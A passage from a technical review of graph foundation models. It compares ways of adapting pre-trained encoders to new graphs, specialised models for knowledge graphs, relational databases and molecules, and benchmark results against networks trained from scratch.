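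Newer table models accept more rows, but developers are also trying to supply fewer. *LoGIC* (2026) groups nearby queries and retrieves a smaller set of labelled nodes for each group. For models with graph adapters, it adds some of the surrounding unlabelled nodes so that messages can still pass. The smaller set must still include the labelled nodes that matter for each query, which is difficult when they are many steps away.

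GraphPFN is also limited to node-level tasks. Its training includes edge prediction, but it needs labelled nodes as context, so it cannot be applied directly to link prediction or whole-graph classification.

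## Adapting a pre-trained model to a new graph

GraphPFN can predict labels on a new graph as soon as it receives some labelled nodes. Most other pre-trained encoders only turn nodes into vectors, so the user has to supply a method for turning those vectors into predictions. These methods range from training nothing to retraining every weight. The table below assumes an encoder with layers 256 wide and a task with seven classes, and its label counts are rough guides.

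| Option | Values trained | Labels needed | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot use | 0 | None | Classes that text can describe |
| In-context learning | 0 | At least one per class | Few labels, or labels that change often |
| Linear classifier on frozen vectors | 1,799 | A few per class | Graphs close to the pre-training data |
| Graph prompt (one vector) | 256 | One to about ten per class | Many small tasks that share one encoder |
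| Low-rank update of one layer (rank 8) | 4,096 | About ten per class | Graphs that differ from the pre-training data |
| Full fine-tuning of one layer | 65,536 | Hundreds or more | Tasks with plenty of labels |

### Training nothing, or only a classifier

Zero-shot use depends on information other than labels, such as the text descriptions of classes in One for All. This works for a new product category that has a good description but no examples. It fails on a graph whose features are only numbers, because the description can't be matched to them.

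With in-context learning, a model can use a new batch of confirmed fraud cases immediately. The computation needed to adapt moves to prediction time, since a model like GraphPFN has to process the labelled nodes along with the queries. Papers use terms like "fine-tuning" loosely. For example, Yu and colleagues list GraphAny under fine-tuning, although it needs no gradient steps on a new graph.

The next option is linear probing, in which the frozen encoder runs once and the user fits a linear classifier to the stored vectors. This is fast, but it works only if the vectors already separate the classes. In *GraphLoRA*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested it on the citation network CiteSeer with ten labels per class. Accuracy was 67.7 per cent with an encoder pre-trained on CiteSeer itself, 57.4 with one pre-trained on PubMed, and 49.4 with one pre-trained on Photo, a network of products.

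### GraphPrompt

A graph prompt is a small set of trainable values that modifies a frozen model's inputs or representations. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GraphPrompt*, start from the observation that pre-training and the user's task often ask for different things. An encoder may learn to predict edges, for example, while the user wants classes. They turn both into comparisons between subgraphs:

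1. In pre-training, the encoder sees a node, one of its neighbours and a node with no edge to it. It learns to make the first node's subgraph more similar to the neighbour's than to the other node's.
2. For the new task, GraphPrompt takes all nodes within a few steps of each labelled node and adds up their vectors. This sum, called the readout, represents the labelled node's subgraph.
3. It averages the readouts of each class to get a class prototype.
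4. It assigns an unlabelled node to the class whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity to the node's own readout.

The prompt is a vector $\mathbf{p}$ that multiplies every node vector $\mathbf{h}_v$, entry by entry, before the sum:

$$\mathbf{s}_x = \sum_{v \in S_x} \mathbf{p} \odot \mathbf{h}_v = \mathbf{p} \odot \sum_{v \in S_x} \mathbf{h}_v.$$

Training changes only $\mathbf{p}$, to move labelled nodes closer to their own class's prototype than to the others. Suppose two classes have prototypes $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$, and an unlabelled node has readout $(1, 1)$. The cosine similarities are 0.71 and 0.89, so the node is assigned to the second class. With a prompt of $(1, 0.2)$, the similarities become 0.98 and 0.94, and the node is assigned to the first class.

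The prompt can be moved outside the sum, as the second form of the equation shows, so it changes the weight of each component but not of each node. It also cannot mix components, so if no component of the frozen vectors helps separate fraudsters from honest accounts, no prompt will create one that does.

The advantage of a prompt is that it has few values to train: 256, for example, compared with 65,536 weights in a 256-by-256 layer. In the Flickr experiment, GraphPrompt had 96 trainable values, compared with 22,183 for a standard GNN. Liu and colleagues tried replacing the vector with a full matrix, which did worse when there were few labels. On whole-graph classification, some competing methods outperformed GraphPrompt once there were about 20 labels per class.

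With one labelled node per class, even a single prompt vector can learn the wrong thing. Each class prototype is then that node's own readout, so the node's similarity to its prototype is 1 whatever the prompt. Training can only push the prototypes of different classes apart, by emphasising components in which the few labelled nodes happen to differ.

Liu and colleagues pre-trained a separate encoder on each dataset they tested, so their experiments show transfer from one task to another on the same data but provide little evidence about transfer to a new graph.

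### Prompts that draw on several source domains

MDGPT, which learns a token for each source domain during pre-training, has no token for a new graph. Li and colleagues describe its solution as "dual prompts". One is a new vector, learned from the target's labels. The other is a weighted mixture of the source tokens $\mathbf{t}_1, \dots, \mathbf{t}_m$:

$$\mathbf{p}_{\text{mix}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \lambda_k \mathbf{t}_k.$$

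The mixture adds only the weights $\lambda_k$, so a model with five source domains needs five new values for it. For a graph of patents, most of the weight might go to citation networks and a little to products. But mixing five tokens can produce only a narrow range of vectors, and if none of the sources resembles the target, most of the adaptation has to come from the new vector. MDGFM similarly pairs a meta prompt, which carries over knowledge from the source domains, with a prompt for the task.

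Because these prompts act on the encoder's input, each training step has to run forward and backward through the whole encoder. Training can therefore take a lot of compute even when few values are trained. GraphPrompt avoids this because it can compute the node vectors once and store them.

Other methods add nodes as well as features. All-in-One learns a small prompt graph and connects it to the user's graph, which changes the structure the encoder receives. Zhou and colleagues warn that inserted subgraphs can be brittle on large or badly mismatched graphs, and that the gains from feature prompts depend on the prompt's design and on how well source and target match.

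### GraphLoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, comes from language models. It keeps a weight matrix $\mathbf{W}_0$ frozen and learns a correction $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$, the product of two thin matrices, so the adapted weights are $\mathbf{W}_0 + \mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$. For a 256-by-256 layer and rank 8, $\mathbf{B}$ is 256 by 8 and $\mathbf{A}$ is 8 by 256, a total of 4,096 trained values.

GraphLoRA, the method of Yang and colleagues, first deals with the features. A linear layer, the projector, maps the target's features to the width that the encoder expects. Training pushes the projected features $\mathbf{z}$ towards the distribution of the source features $\mathbf{x}$ by reducing their maximum mean discrepancy:

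$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mmd}} = \text{mean}\ k(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{z}') - 2\ \text{mean}\ k(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{x}) + \text{mean}\ k(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}').$$

The kernel $k$ is large when two vectors are close. The first term spreads the target nodes out, and the middle term draws them towards the source nodes. Spreading all pairs equally would separate neighbours that should stay similar, so GraphLoRA weights each pair of target nodes by $\log(1 + 1/S_{ij})$, where $S_{ij}$ measures how strongly the graph connects them. A pair with $S_{ij} = 0.5$ gets a weight of 1.1, and a pair with $S_{ij} = 0.01$ gets 4.6.

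As with SVD, the aligned columns may still differ in meaning, and only the labels can correct a bad pairing.

GraphLoRA then runs a small trainable network beside the frozen one and adds their outputs at every layer:

$$\mathbf{H}' = \text{GNN}(\mathbf{H}; \mathbf{W}_0) + \text{GNN}'(\mathbf{H}; \mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}).$$

A contrastive loss trains the two networks to produce similar outputs for each node, and another term encourages predictions that give linked nodes the same label. Ordinary LoRA can add $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$ to the old weights after training, so predictions take no longer than before. GraphLoRA cannot merge its networks this way because each computes its own non-linear attention.

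Yang and colleagues say GraphLoRA tunes only 20 per cent of the parameters, but this figure appears to leave out the projector. A linear layer from Cora's 1,433 features to PubMed's 500 has 716,500 weights, more than the frozen encoder's main weight matrices.

Their ablations suggest that the parallel network is not the main source of the gains. On CiteSeer, with ten labels per class and an encoder pre-trained on PubMed, the full method scored 74.6 per cent. The score fell to 73.7 without the parallel network and its contrastive loss, to 69.2 without the feature alignment loss, and to 68.1 without the reward for matching neighbours. This reward assumes homophily. Yu and colleagues list homophily ratios between 0.78 and 0.83 for four of the five main test graphs, though they do not list CiteSeer. The results may therefore not carry over to a fraud network, where homophily may be lower.

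### Full fine-tuning and the RoFt-Mol benchmark

Full fine-tuning can correct any part of the encoder, but with few labels it can also damage useful parts. *RoFt-Mol* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared full fine-tuning with seven more conservative methods on molecules. The comparison covered six pre-trained models (three self-supervised and three supervised) and 12 datasets (eight for classification and four for regression), with fine-tuning on 50, 100 or 500 molecules or on the whole training set. The test molecules were chosen at random, had different core structures from the training molecules (the scaffold split) or were larger than them (the size split).

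The methods form three groups:

- Partial methods train only some of the weights. Linear probing trains the output layer, surgical fine-tuning also trains one chosen layer of the encoder, and LP-FT trains the output layer first and then everything.
- Weight-based methods stay near the pre-trained weights. WiSE-FT fine-tunes fully and then averages the old and new weights, $(1-\alpha)\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\theta_{\text{ft}}$. L²-SP adds a penalty $\frac{\delta}{2}\|\theta - \theta_{\text{pre}}\|^2$ during training.
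- Representation-based methods constrain the encoder's outputs. Feature-map penalises distance from the pre-trained outputs, and BSS suppresses their weakest components.

L²-SP also amounts to averaging, but with a different mixture for each direction in weight space. If the loss near its minimum is roughly quadratic, with curvature $\lambda$ in some direction, the weights in that direction settle at

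$$\tilde{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \delta}\,\theta_{\text{ft}} + \frac{\delta}{\lambda + \delta}\,\theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

With $\delta = 1$, a direction with curvature 9 takes 90 per cent of its value from fine-tuning and one with curvature 0.1 takes only 9 per cent, so the weights move furthest where the labels provide strong evidence.

The next table gives the average AUC on five classification datasets with 50 labelled molecules. AUC is the chance, in per cent, that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50. Mole-BERT is self-supervised and Graphium-Toy is supervised.

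| Method | Mole-BERT, random | Mole-BERT, scaffold | Mole-BERT, size | Graphium-Toy, random | Graphium-Toy, scaffold | Graphium-Toy, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 69.7 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 63.7 | 58.8 |
| Linear probing | 67.9 | 59.5 | 56.5 | 70.3 | 66.9 | 54.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.3 | 62.9 | 64.4 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 58.9 |
| L²-SP | 70.3 | 62.0 | 64.1 | 70.4 | 70.5 | 64.3 |
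| Feature-map | 69.3 | 59.3 | 63.5 | 73.8 | 68.9 | 64.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the choice of fine-tuning method depends first on how the model was pre-trained. For self-supervised models with few labels, they recommend WiSE-FT for classification and L²-SP for regression. For supervised models, they favour methods that preserve the pre-trained outputs, such as Feature-map, because those outputs already contain information relevant to the task.

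The table only partly supports this. L²-SP has the best average for Graphium-Toy on the scaffold split. WiSE-FT's lead over full fine-tuning on Mole-BERT's size split comes almost entirely from one dataset, BACE, where full fine-tuning scored below chance. With 100 labels on that split, WiSE-FT scored 62.2, full fine-tuning 64.6 and L²-SP 66.2. L²-SP looks like the safer default when labels are few and the test data differ from the training data.

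Cautious fine-tuning methods help less when labels are plentiful. With the whole training set and the scaffold split, none of the seven alternatives had a better average than full fine-tuning for Mole-BERT. But for Graphium-Toy, surgical fine-tuning beat full fine-tuning by 76.3 to 74.0.

### Overfitting, forgetting and oversized validation sets

The usual sign of overfitting is a training loss near zero while accuracy on held-out labels stops improving or falls. Another sign is that results change sharply depending on which nodes are labelled. For example, GraphPrompt's one-label accuracy on the protein dataset ENZYMES had a standard deviation of 11 points. Yu and colleagues therefore draw 50 different sets of labelled examples for each dataset, and a user can do the same with fewer draws.

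Fine-tuning can make a model forget an earlier task. Yang and colleagues pre-trained on PubMed, fine-tuned on the product network Computer and then retested on PubMed. Accuracy fell from 79.5 to 59.6 per cent with full fine-tuning, and from 80.9 to 79.9 with GraphLoRA. A user who keeps a copy of the original weights can go back to them for the earlier task. Forgetting does more damage when it affects the target graph, because the model may lose knowledge that is useful for the unlabelled nodes but not for the few labelled ones. Freezing the encoder prevents this, but it also preserves the encoder's flaws, including any hidden backdoor.

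Many few-shot results depend on far more labels than the few used for training. GraphLoRA's ten-shot tests train on ten nodes per class, test on 80 per cent of all nodes and use the rest for validation. On PubMed, that is 30 labels for training and about 3,900 for validation. A user who had 3,900 labels would train on most of them. GraphPrompt's protocol is fairer because it pairs each training set with a validation set of the same size.

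RoFt-Mol also keeps its full validation sets in the few-shot tests, which matters most for DWiSE-FT, Liu and colleagues' new method. It is a version of WiSE-FT with a separate $\alpha$ for each layer, learned by gradient descent on the validation labels. With 50 training labels on the size split of Esol, a solubility dataset, DWiSE-FT had an error of 1.49, compared with 2.37 for the best other method. The split orders molecules by size, so the validation molecules are closer in size to the test molecules than the training ones are, and access to their labels may explain much of the gain.

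### Choosing a method

1. Count all the labels, including those for validation, and set some aside for a final test. With fewer than about ten per class, use default settings or cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part, because a tiny validation set cannot reliably rank many settings.
2. With no labels, use a zero-shot model if both the features and the classes have good text descriptions. Otherwise, label a few nodes first.
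3. Measure the distance from the pre-training data. Classify held-out nodes by the nearest class average, once with the encoder's vectors and once with the raw features. If the encoder's vectors do no better, a prompt on the readout or a linear classifier is unlikely to help much.
4. With up to about ten labels per class, try an in-context model first. If predictions have to be fast and the encoder passed the distance test, use a prompt or a linear classifier on stored vectors.
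5. With tens or hundreds of labels per class, compare a linear classifier with L²-SP or a low-rank update. Prefer the update if the graph is far from the pre-training data, and add feature alignment if its columns differ.
6. With thousands of labels, try full fine-tuning, and train an ordinary GNN from scratch for comparison. Adaptation may not even save time. When Yang and colleagues timed the methods on five small graphs, GraphLoRA took 31 seconds on average to fine-tune, while a graph convolutional network took six seconds to train from scratch.
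7. If the most accurate model is too slow, consider distillation, which Wang and colleagues list among the adaptation methods. The slow model labels many nodes, and a small, fast network learns to reproduce its answers.

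## Models for one kind of graph: knowledge graphs, databases and molecules

A general graph model has to infer what the columns of each new graph mean. Models built for one kind of graph can avoid much of this work because part of the input stays the same. Molecules are made from a shared set of elements, such as carbon. Databases have named columns and explicit links between tables. Knowledge graphs differ in their types of relation, but those relations connect to one another in recurring ways.

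### How ULTRA handles relations it has never seen

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Ada, authored, *Tides*). The usual task is to complete a triple such as (Ada, genre, ?). Older models learned a vector for every entity and relation in one graph, so they could not run on another. Later models accepted new entities but only relations seen in training. *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Galkin, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ULTRA, which also accepts new relations because it describes each relation by how its heads and tails overlap with those of other relations.

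Here are two small graphs with no names in common:

| Books | Medicine |
|---|---|
| Ada – authored → *Tides* | Orbis – developed → Drug 7 |
| Ada – collaborated with → Ben | Orbis – partnered with → North Clinic |
| *Tides* – genre → satire | Drug 7 – area → asthma |
| Ben – genre → satire | North Clinic – area → asthma |

ULTRA first builds a graph of relations, in which each relation is a node. Let $\mathbf{H}$ be a table with one row per entity and one column per relation, with a 1 wherever the entity is a head of that relation, and let $\mathbf{T}$ be the same table for tails. With the relations in the order authored, collaborated, genre, the book graph gives

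$$\mathbf{H}^\top\mathbf{H} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{T}^\top\mathbf{H} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix shows that "authored" and "collaborated" share a head, Ada, so they get a head-to-head edge. The second shows that *Tides*, a tail of "authored", and Ben, a tail of "collaborated", are both heads of "genre", so each of those two relations gets a tail-to-head edge to "genre". The other two edge types are head-to-tail and tail-to-tail. ULTRA also adds the inverse of every relation, which this example leaves out.

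To answer (Ada, genre, ?), ULTRA then runs two GNNs:

1. The first works on the graph of relations. It starts with a vector of ones at "genre" and zeros elsewhere, and produces a vector for each relation that describes its position relative to "genre".
2. The second works on the original graph. It places the vector for "genre" on Ada and zeros on all other entities, then passes messages along the facts. A message from entity $u$ along relation $r$ is $\mathbf{h}_u \odot g(\mathbf{r})$, where $g$ is a small learned network. After two rounds, signals from Ada have reached "satire" through both *Tides* and Ben.
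3. A last small network turns each entity's vector into a score.

The medical graph has exactly the same structure, so ULTRA gives "asthma" the same score for (Orbis, area, ?) as it gives "satire" for (Ada, genre, ?), regardless of its weights. The only relation-specific values it learns are vectors for the four edge types, and these types exist in every knowledge graph.

In this example, ULTRA gives "authored" and "collaborated" the same vector for a question about genre, because swapping the two relations leaves the graph of relations unchanged. But an author's book is better evidence of genre than a colleague's taste. In larger graphs, such relations usually get different vectors. A later model, SEMMA, adds text embeddings of the relations' names.

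### How good the predictions are

The standard score is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer. Ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give $(1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53$.

Galkin and colleagues pre-trained ULTRA, which has only 177,000 parameters, on three graphs drawn from Freebase, WordNet and Wikidata. They then tested it without further training on 40 other graphs with comparable results. Its MRR averaged 0.395, compared with 0.344 for the best published model trained on each graph. ULTRA scored higher on the 27 graphs where the test entities were new to the trained models (0.435 to 0.342), but lower on the 13 where those models had seen the test entities in training (0.312 to 0.348).

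Part of this lead comes from ULTRA's architecture. When Galkin and colleagues trained the same network from scratch on each of 54 graphs, it averaged 0.393. The pre-trained version averaged 0.366 without further training and 0.408 after fine-tuning. Pre-training therefore saves a lot of computing, and a short fine-tuning run adds a little accuracy.

Zero-shot ULTRA beat the networks trained from scratch on only one group of graphs, the 18 with new entities but no new relations. *QORH* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that the usual test sets of this kind are pieces of larger graphs, including two that ULTRA was pre-trained on. Eight of the 18 graphs come from those two, so some test facts may have appeared in pre-training.

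Progress since 2023 has been modest. Pradel (2026), in *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary*, compares the published scores of ULTRA and four successors on 25 graphs. TRIX, the best successor, averages 0.462 and ULTRA 0.447. But when Pradel ran ULTRA's released weights on the same graphs, the average was 0.430, so two implementations of ULTRA differ by 0.017, slightly more than TRIX's lead of 0.015. Pre-training ULTRA on more than three graphs did not improve it further, and Galkin and colleagues saw no significant gain from enlarging the model.

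Pradel's own experiment suggests that much of ULTRA's machinery is unnecessary. It rewrites the data so that every fact becomes a node, with edges to its head, its tail and a nameless node for its relation. All graphs then use the same six edge types, and an ordinary GNN can process them. A graph attention network trained for 30 minutes on 4,245 facts averaged 0.356 on 40 new graphs, against 0.373 for ULTRA. On the 13 graphs from sources that neither model had trained on, the scores were almost equal, at 0.361 and 0.362. However, the rewriting multiplies the number of nodes by about 20. The network also did very badly on a graph that contained five entities without any facts, because it ranked those five first for nearly every question.

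### Databases as graphs

A relational database is a set of linked tables. Each row has a primary key, such as a customer number, and rows in other tables refer to that row through foreign keys. To make a graph, a program turns every row into a node and every foreign-key reference into an edge. An order has edges to its customer and its product, so a customer's past orders are each one edge away from the customer.

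These links carry some information by themselves. Pradel tested whether a network pre-trained only on knowledge graphs could restore hidden links in a Formula 1 database without any cell values or column names. For links to drivers and constructors, the correct row was among the network's top ten predictions between 78 and 100 per cent of the time. For links to races, it did little better than chance, since races are hard to tell apart without their dates and places. Practical systems therefore have to use the cell values as well.

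They also must not use information from after the time of the prediction. Suppose a shop wants to know on 1 June which customers will buy something in the next 30 days. The system must ignore every row dated 1 June or later. To get labelled examples, it builds the graph as it stood on 1 May and takes the labels from purchases made during May. This filter relies on accurate timestamps. If the shop overwrites a customer's row when an account closes but the row keeps its old date, the filter can let through information about a closure that hadn't happened yet.

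### Predicting on an unseen database

*Relational Transformer* (Ranjan, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2025) treats every cell in a database as a token, which combines the cell's value with a text embedding of its column and table names, such as "price of product". Starting from the row that contains the cell to be predicted, the model follows keys to collect up to 1,024 cells. It then lets cells exchange information within a column, within a row and its parent rows, and along links from child rows. The model is trained to fill in hidden cells. A task's labels are stored in their own table, so the model predicts a label in the same way, by filling in a cell.

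The model was tested on RelBench, a benchmark of real databases with forecasting tasks such as whether a customer will leave. On ten classification tasks from databases excluded from pre-training, it averaged an AUROC of 69.7, where guessing scores 50. Averaging each customer's or driver's own past labels scored 66.7, and beat the model on four of the ten tasks. When Ranjan and colleagues removed those past labels from the input, the model's score fell from 70.1 to 53.8, so most of the ability it transfers is extrapolating from an entity's own history. The abstract claims 93 per cent of supervised performance, but that figure is for a model given extra pre-training on the target database. For an unseen database the figure is 90 per cent, and Ranjan and colleagues still chose the best checkpoint separately for each target task.

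They call this zero-shot because no weights change. *No Need to Train Your RDB Foundation Model* (2026) notes that the term has no agreed meaning for databases. An earlier model, Griffin, meets a stricter definition that allows no labels at prediction time, but its average is only about 64.

KumoRFM-2, a commercial model from Kumo AI, relies on labelled examples, up to 10,000 in its published tests. According to *KumoRFM-2* (Hudovernik, López and colleagues, 2026), the model inserts the known labels into the tables at the start so that it can pick out relevant columns early. One network compares cells within each table, then a larger one passes information along the keys and between the labelled examples. Kumo AI pre-trained the model on synthetic data and public databases.

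The third approach uses no relational pre-training. RDBLearn and TabPFN-Rel flatten the database into one table, much as G2T-FM flattens a graph, and pass it to a tabular foundation model. For example, a customer's row might gain the number of past orders, their average price and the share that arrived late.

Hudovernik and colleagues point out that such summaries lose information about which values occurred together. Suppose one customer had a late, expensive order and a prompt, cheap one, while another had a late, cheap order and a prompt, expensive one. In both cases half the orders were late and half were expensive, so the two rows are identical. If customers leave when an expensive order arrives late, the table model cannot identify which of them is at risk. On an artificial task of this kind, KumoRFM-2 separated the classes perfectly and flattening did no better than chance. Automatic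 flattening would not add a column for this pattern, though an analyst who suspected it could.

### What the RelBench results show

Kumo AI reports that its KumoRFM-2 was the first model of its kind to beat networks trained for each task. It averaged 79.6 on the 12 classification tasks in the first version of RelBench, while RelGNN, the best trained network in the comparison, averaged 78.1.

*Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (Hayler, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two scores are not comparable. The paper comes mostly from Prior Labs, which makes the rival TabPFN-Rel. RelBench freezes each database at a fixed date, but KumoRFM-2 and the Relational Transformer models use everything recorded up to the moment of each prediction. This matters only for the Formula 1 database, where the test period lasts years. There, the extra data raises scores by more than ten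 points on each of two tasks. That adds at least 1.7 points to the average over 12 tasks, which is more than KumoRFM-2's lead. Another database, on event attendance, leaked future information until its maintainers fixed it in early 2026.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen*, leave out both databases. Their averages for the remaining eight classification tasks include these:

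| Model | How it adapts | Average AUROC | Origin of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-Rel | In-context | 76.7 | Vendor (Prior Labs) |
| RelAgent | Trained for each task | 76.4 | Its developers |
| RelGNN | Trained for each task | 76.2 | Its developers |
| KumoRFM-2 | In-context | 75.7 | Vendor (Kumo AI) |
| RDBLearn | In-context | 75.3 | Its developers (Xu and colleagues) |
| KumoRFM-2, partly re-run | In-context | 74.8 | Rival vendor (Prior Labs) |

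The best and worst scores differ by less than two points, and the models' developers or vendors had a stake in nearly all of them. The safest conclusion is that in-context models now roughly match networks trained for each task. That is still a considerable achievement, because in-context models need no training on the new database.

The table does not settle whether flattening is better than working on the graph. Xu and colleagues favour flattening, and on SALT, a set of business records from the software company SAP, their RDBLearn scored 0.88 in MRR against KumoRFM-2's 0.82. But on RelBench's regression tasks, their figures show KumoRFM-2 with a lower error than either flattening method, even when they re-ran it themselves. The two designs also overlap more than they appear to, since Xu and colleagues inspected KumoRFM-2's code and found that it relies heavily on the architecture of TabICLv2,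 a tabular foundation model.

### Doing more with fewer labels

Ranjan, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026) designed *RT-J*, the successor to the Relational Transformer, for databases with few labelled examples. They enlarged the model to 86 million parameters and collected 639 real databases for pre-training. A language model proposed forecasting tasks for these databases, and automatic checks removed the unusable tasks, leaving 6,023. Unlike its predecessor, RT-J chooses its examples by starting thousands of random walks at the row it is making a prediction about and picking the labelled rows they visit most often. To predict whether someone will click on a shoe advert, it tends to pick people linked to the same adverts or shoes as that person.

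On RelBench's regression tasks, RT-J with about 225 examples per prediction matched flattening methods that used roughly ten times as many. On classification tasks, its lead over those methods was largest with very few examples and disappeared at the highest number tested.

That efficiency is per prediction, however, and RT-J picks new examples for every row. Xu and colleagues counted all the labels it used over a whole test set. With its best settings, RT-J used about 95,000 different labels per classification task and averaged 74.5, while a version of RDBLearn that used the same set of about 7,800 labels for every prediction averaged 75.0. RT-J's results therefore show that it needs little input for each prediction, but they are weaker evidence that it suits a company with only 225 labels in total, because it could not choose the most relevant ones from a large pool.

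Claims to lead the field change quickly. RelArena-α, a leaderboard from Prior Labs and researchers at Stanford, re-runs methods under common rules. RT-J's developers report that a fine-tuned version of their synthetic-data model ranked first on it, while *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report from Prior Labs, puts TabPFN-Rel first. Broader tests may last longer than either ranking. For example, *RelBench v2* (2026) raises the number of databases from seven to eleven and adds new types of task.

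### Molecules and materials

For atoms, the common input comes from physics. An atomistic model such as Meta's UMA receives the element and position of every atom. Programs of this type usually draw an edge between any two atoms closer than a set distance. The model predicts the energy $E$ of the arrangement, and the force on each atom is the direction and rate at which the energy falls as that atom moves:

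$$\mathbf{F}_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{r}_i},$$

where $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the atom's position. For example, if stretching a bond by $x$ ångströms costs $E = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 30\,x^2$ electronvolts, a stretch of 0.1 costs 0.15 eV and pulls the atoms back with a force of 3 eV per ångström. A simulation uses the forces to move every atom a tiny step, asks for new forces, and repeats this many thousands of times. Chemists can then watch a crystal melt or a molecule settle on a catalyst.

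The training labels come from quantum-chemical calculations, mostly density functional theory, which approximates how electrons behave. One calculation can take hours, while a trained network approximates the result in a fraction of a second. Even a network that matched the calculations perfectly would reproduce their errors. Energies computed with different settings are not interchangeable, which complicates training on several datasets at once.

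UMA's developers trained it jointly on several such collections, and they test it on materials, catalysts, molecules and molecular crystals. The results in *UMA* (2025) are uneven:

| Test | UMA-S-1.1 | UMA-S-1.2 | UMA-M-1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying stable crystals (F1, higher is better) | 0.913 | 0.921 | 0.929 |
| Adsorption on catalysts (success rate, per cent) | 66.8 | 66.2 | 72.3 |
| Molecules moved far apart (error, meV) | 194.7 | 32.2 | 138.1 |
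| Energy of molecular crystals (error, kJ/mol) | 2.13 | 3.02 | 3.24 |

S stands for small and M for medium. All three versions are good at recognising stable crystals, but they fail on between a quarter and a third of the catalyst tests. A network that passes messages between nearby atoms is naturally weak at modelling forces between distant molecules. The newer small model reduced the error on these forces by more than 80 per cent and did far better than the medium one. The older small model is still the best on molecular crystals. Its lead matters because rival crystal forms of a drug can differ by only a kilojoule or two per mole, so an error of three kilojoules per mole can put them in the wrong order.

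Researchers have also found "systematic softening" in universal models of this kind, meaning the predicted energy rises too gently as atoms leave their resting positions. If a model learned 24 instead of 30 in the bond example, the force at 0.1 ångströms would be 2.4, and the bond would vibrate about 11 per cent too slowly, because the frequency depends on the square root of that number. The resting position would still be right, so testing only on relaxed structures would not reveal the fault.

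Another limit is how much of the periodic table a model covers. *Expanding Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials to 97 Elements Towards Nuclear Applications* (2026) presents MACE-Osaka26, a single model for molecules, crystals and heavy-element compounds. Its average energy error on held-out crystals is 29.3 meV per atom, down from 33.7 for its predecessor. The new model's error is equivalent to about 0.6 eV for a cell of 20 atoms. There was too little heavy-element data to set some aside for testing, so the model's accuracy on heavy-element compounds is known only for structures it was trained on.

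### Are these graph foundation models?

These models are arguably the clearest successes so far. They run on inputs that were not in their training data, and people use the same weights for many purposes. Mao and colleagues count them among the field's successes, as does Bahi, though Bahi calls the evidence for graph foundation models as a whole "suggestive rather than settled".

The case against calling atomistic models graph foundation models depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues' strict version excludes a model that predicts only energies and forces, however many kinds of matter it covers. Developers of atomistic models mostly call them "universal interatomic potentials". The edges in their data are a computational convenience, since the atoms' positions already determine them, and the models transfer physics from one material to another. UMA's success is therefore strong evidence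 that pre-training works when all the graphs obey the same physical law, but little evidence about whether it transfers from citation graphs to graphs of bank accounts.

Power grids offer a similar opportunity, but the work is at an earlier stage. GridFM treats buses, the junctions of a grid, as nodes and transmission lines as edges. According to *gridfm-datakit-v1* (2025), GridFM's software trains neural networks to fill in hidden values and penalizes answers that violate the power balance equations. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the first version handles only power flow, the calculation of voltages and flows across the grid. The review leaves open whether one model will ever cover the other grid tasks.

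### When to choose a specialised model

A specialised model is the better choice when the data has structure that a general model would discard. Converting a molecule to a graph of atoms and bonds loses the atoms' positions, which determine the forces on them. Treating a database as an ordinary graph loses the dates needed to keep later records from leaking into a prediction. Most general models also ignore edge types, and a knowledge graph is nearly meaningless without them.

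Specialising further can help. *Radial Kernel Attention for Global Feature Exchange* (2026) describes a polymer model with 20 million parameters whose force errors are 28 per cent lower than those of UMA-S-1.2.1, which has 291 million parameters and also trained on that polymer collection. The two models also differ in architecture and training, so specialisation may not be the whole reason. Even so, a laboratory that studies only polymers has little use for UMA's coverage of catalysts.

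For databases, the amount of training data helps in choosing between an in-context model and a trained network. In Kumo AI's results, KumoRFM-2 beat the trained networks on the four databases with up to about 117,000 training examples per task, though two of those four have the timing and leakage problems. The trained networks did slightly better on the three databases with millions of examples. A company with a new question every week should start with an in-context model, and flattening is the easiest one to try. For a single forecast that runs every day on millions of labelled rows, it is worth training a network as well. Fine-tuning is also worthwhile for a large, stable knowledge graph, since it raised ULTRA's average MRR from 0.312 to 0.379.

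## Measuring accuracy against networks trained from scratch

A pre-trained model is worth using if it predicts better than a network trained only on the user's own graph, or about as well for less work. Two evaluations from 2026 make this comparison and seem to disagree. Platonov and colleagues found that six of nine graph foundation models did worse than tuned GNNs on every dataset they could run on. Yu and colleagues found that the leading models usually beat GNNs trained from scratch. The two studies have only three models in common and use very different numbers of labels.

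### Nine models on industrial data

*GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) contains 14 datasets from industry, covering subjects that include products, road segments, reviewers and websites. Platonov and colleagues use the ten with fewer than a million nodes, four for classification and six for regression. They train on the labels of a random 10 per cent of nodes, validate on another 10 per cent and test on the rest. That gives about 1,200 training labels on the smallest graph and 17,000 on the largest.

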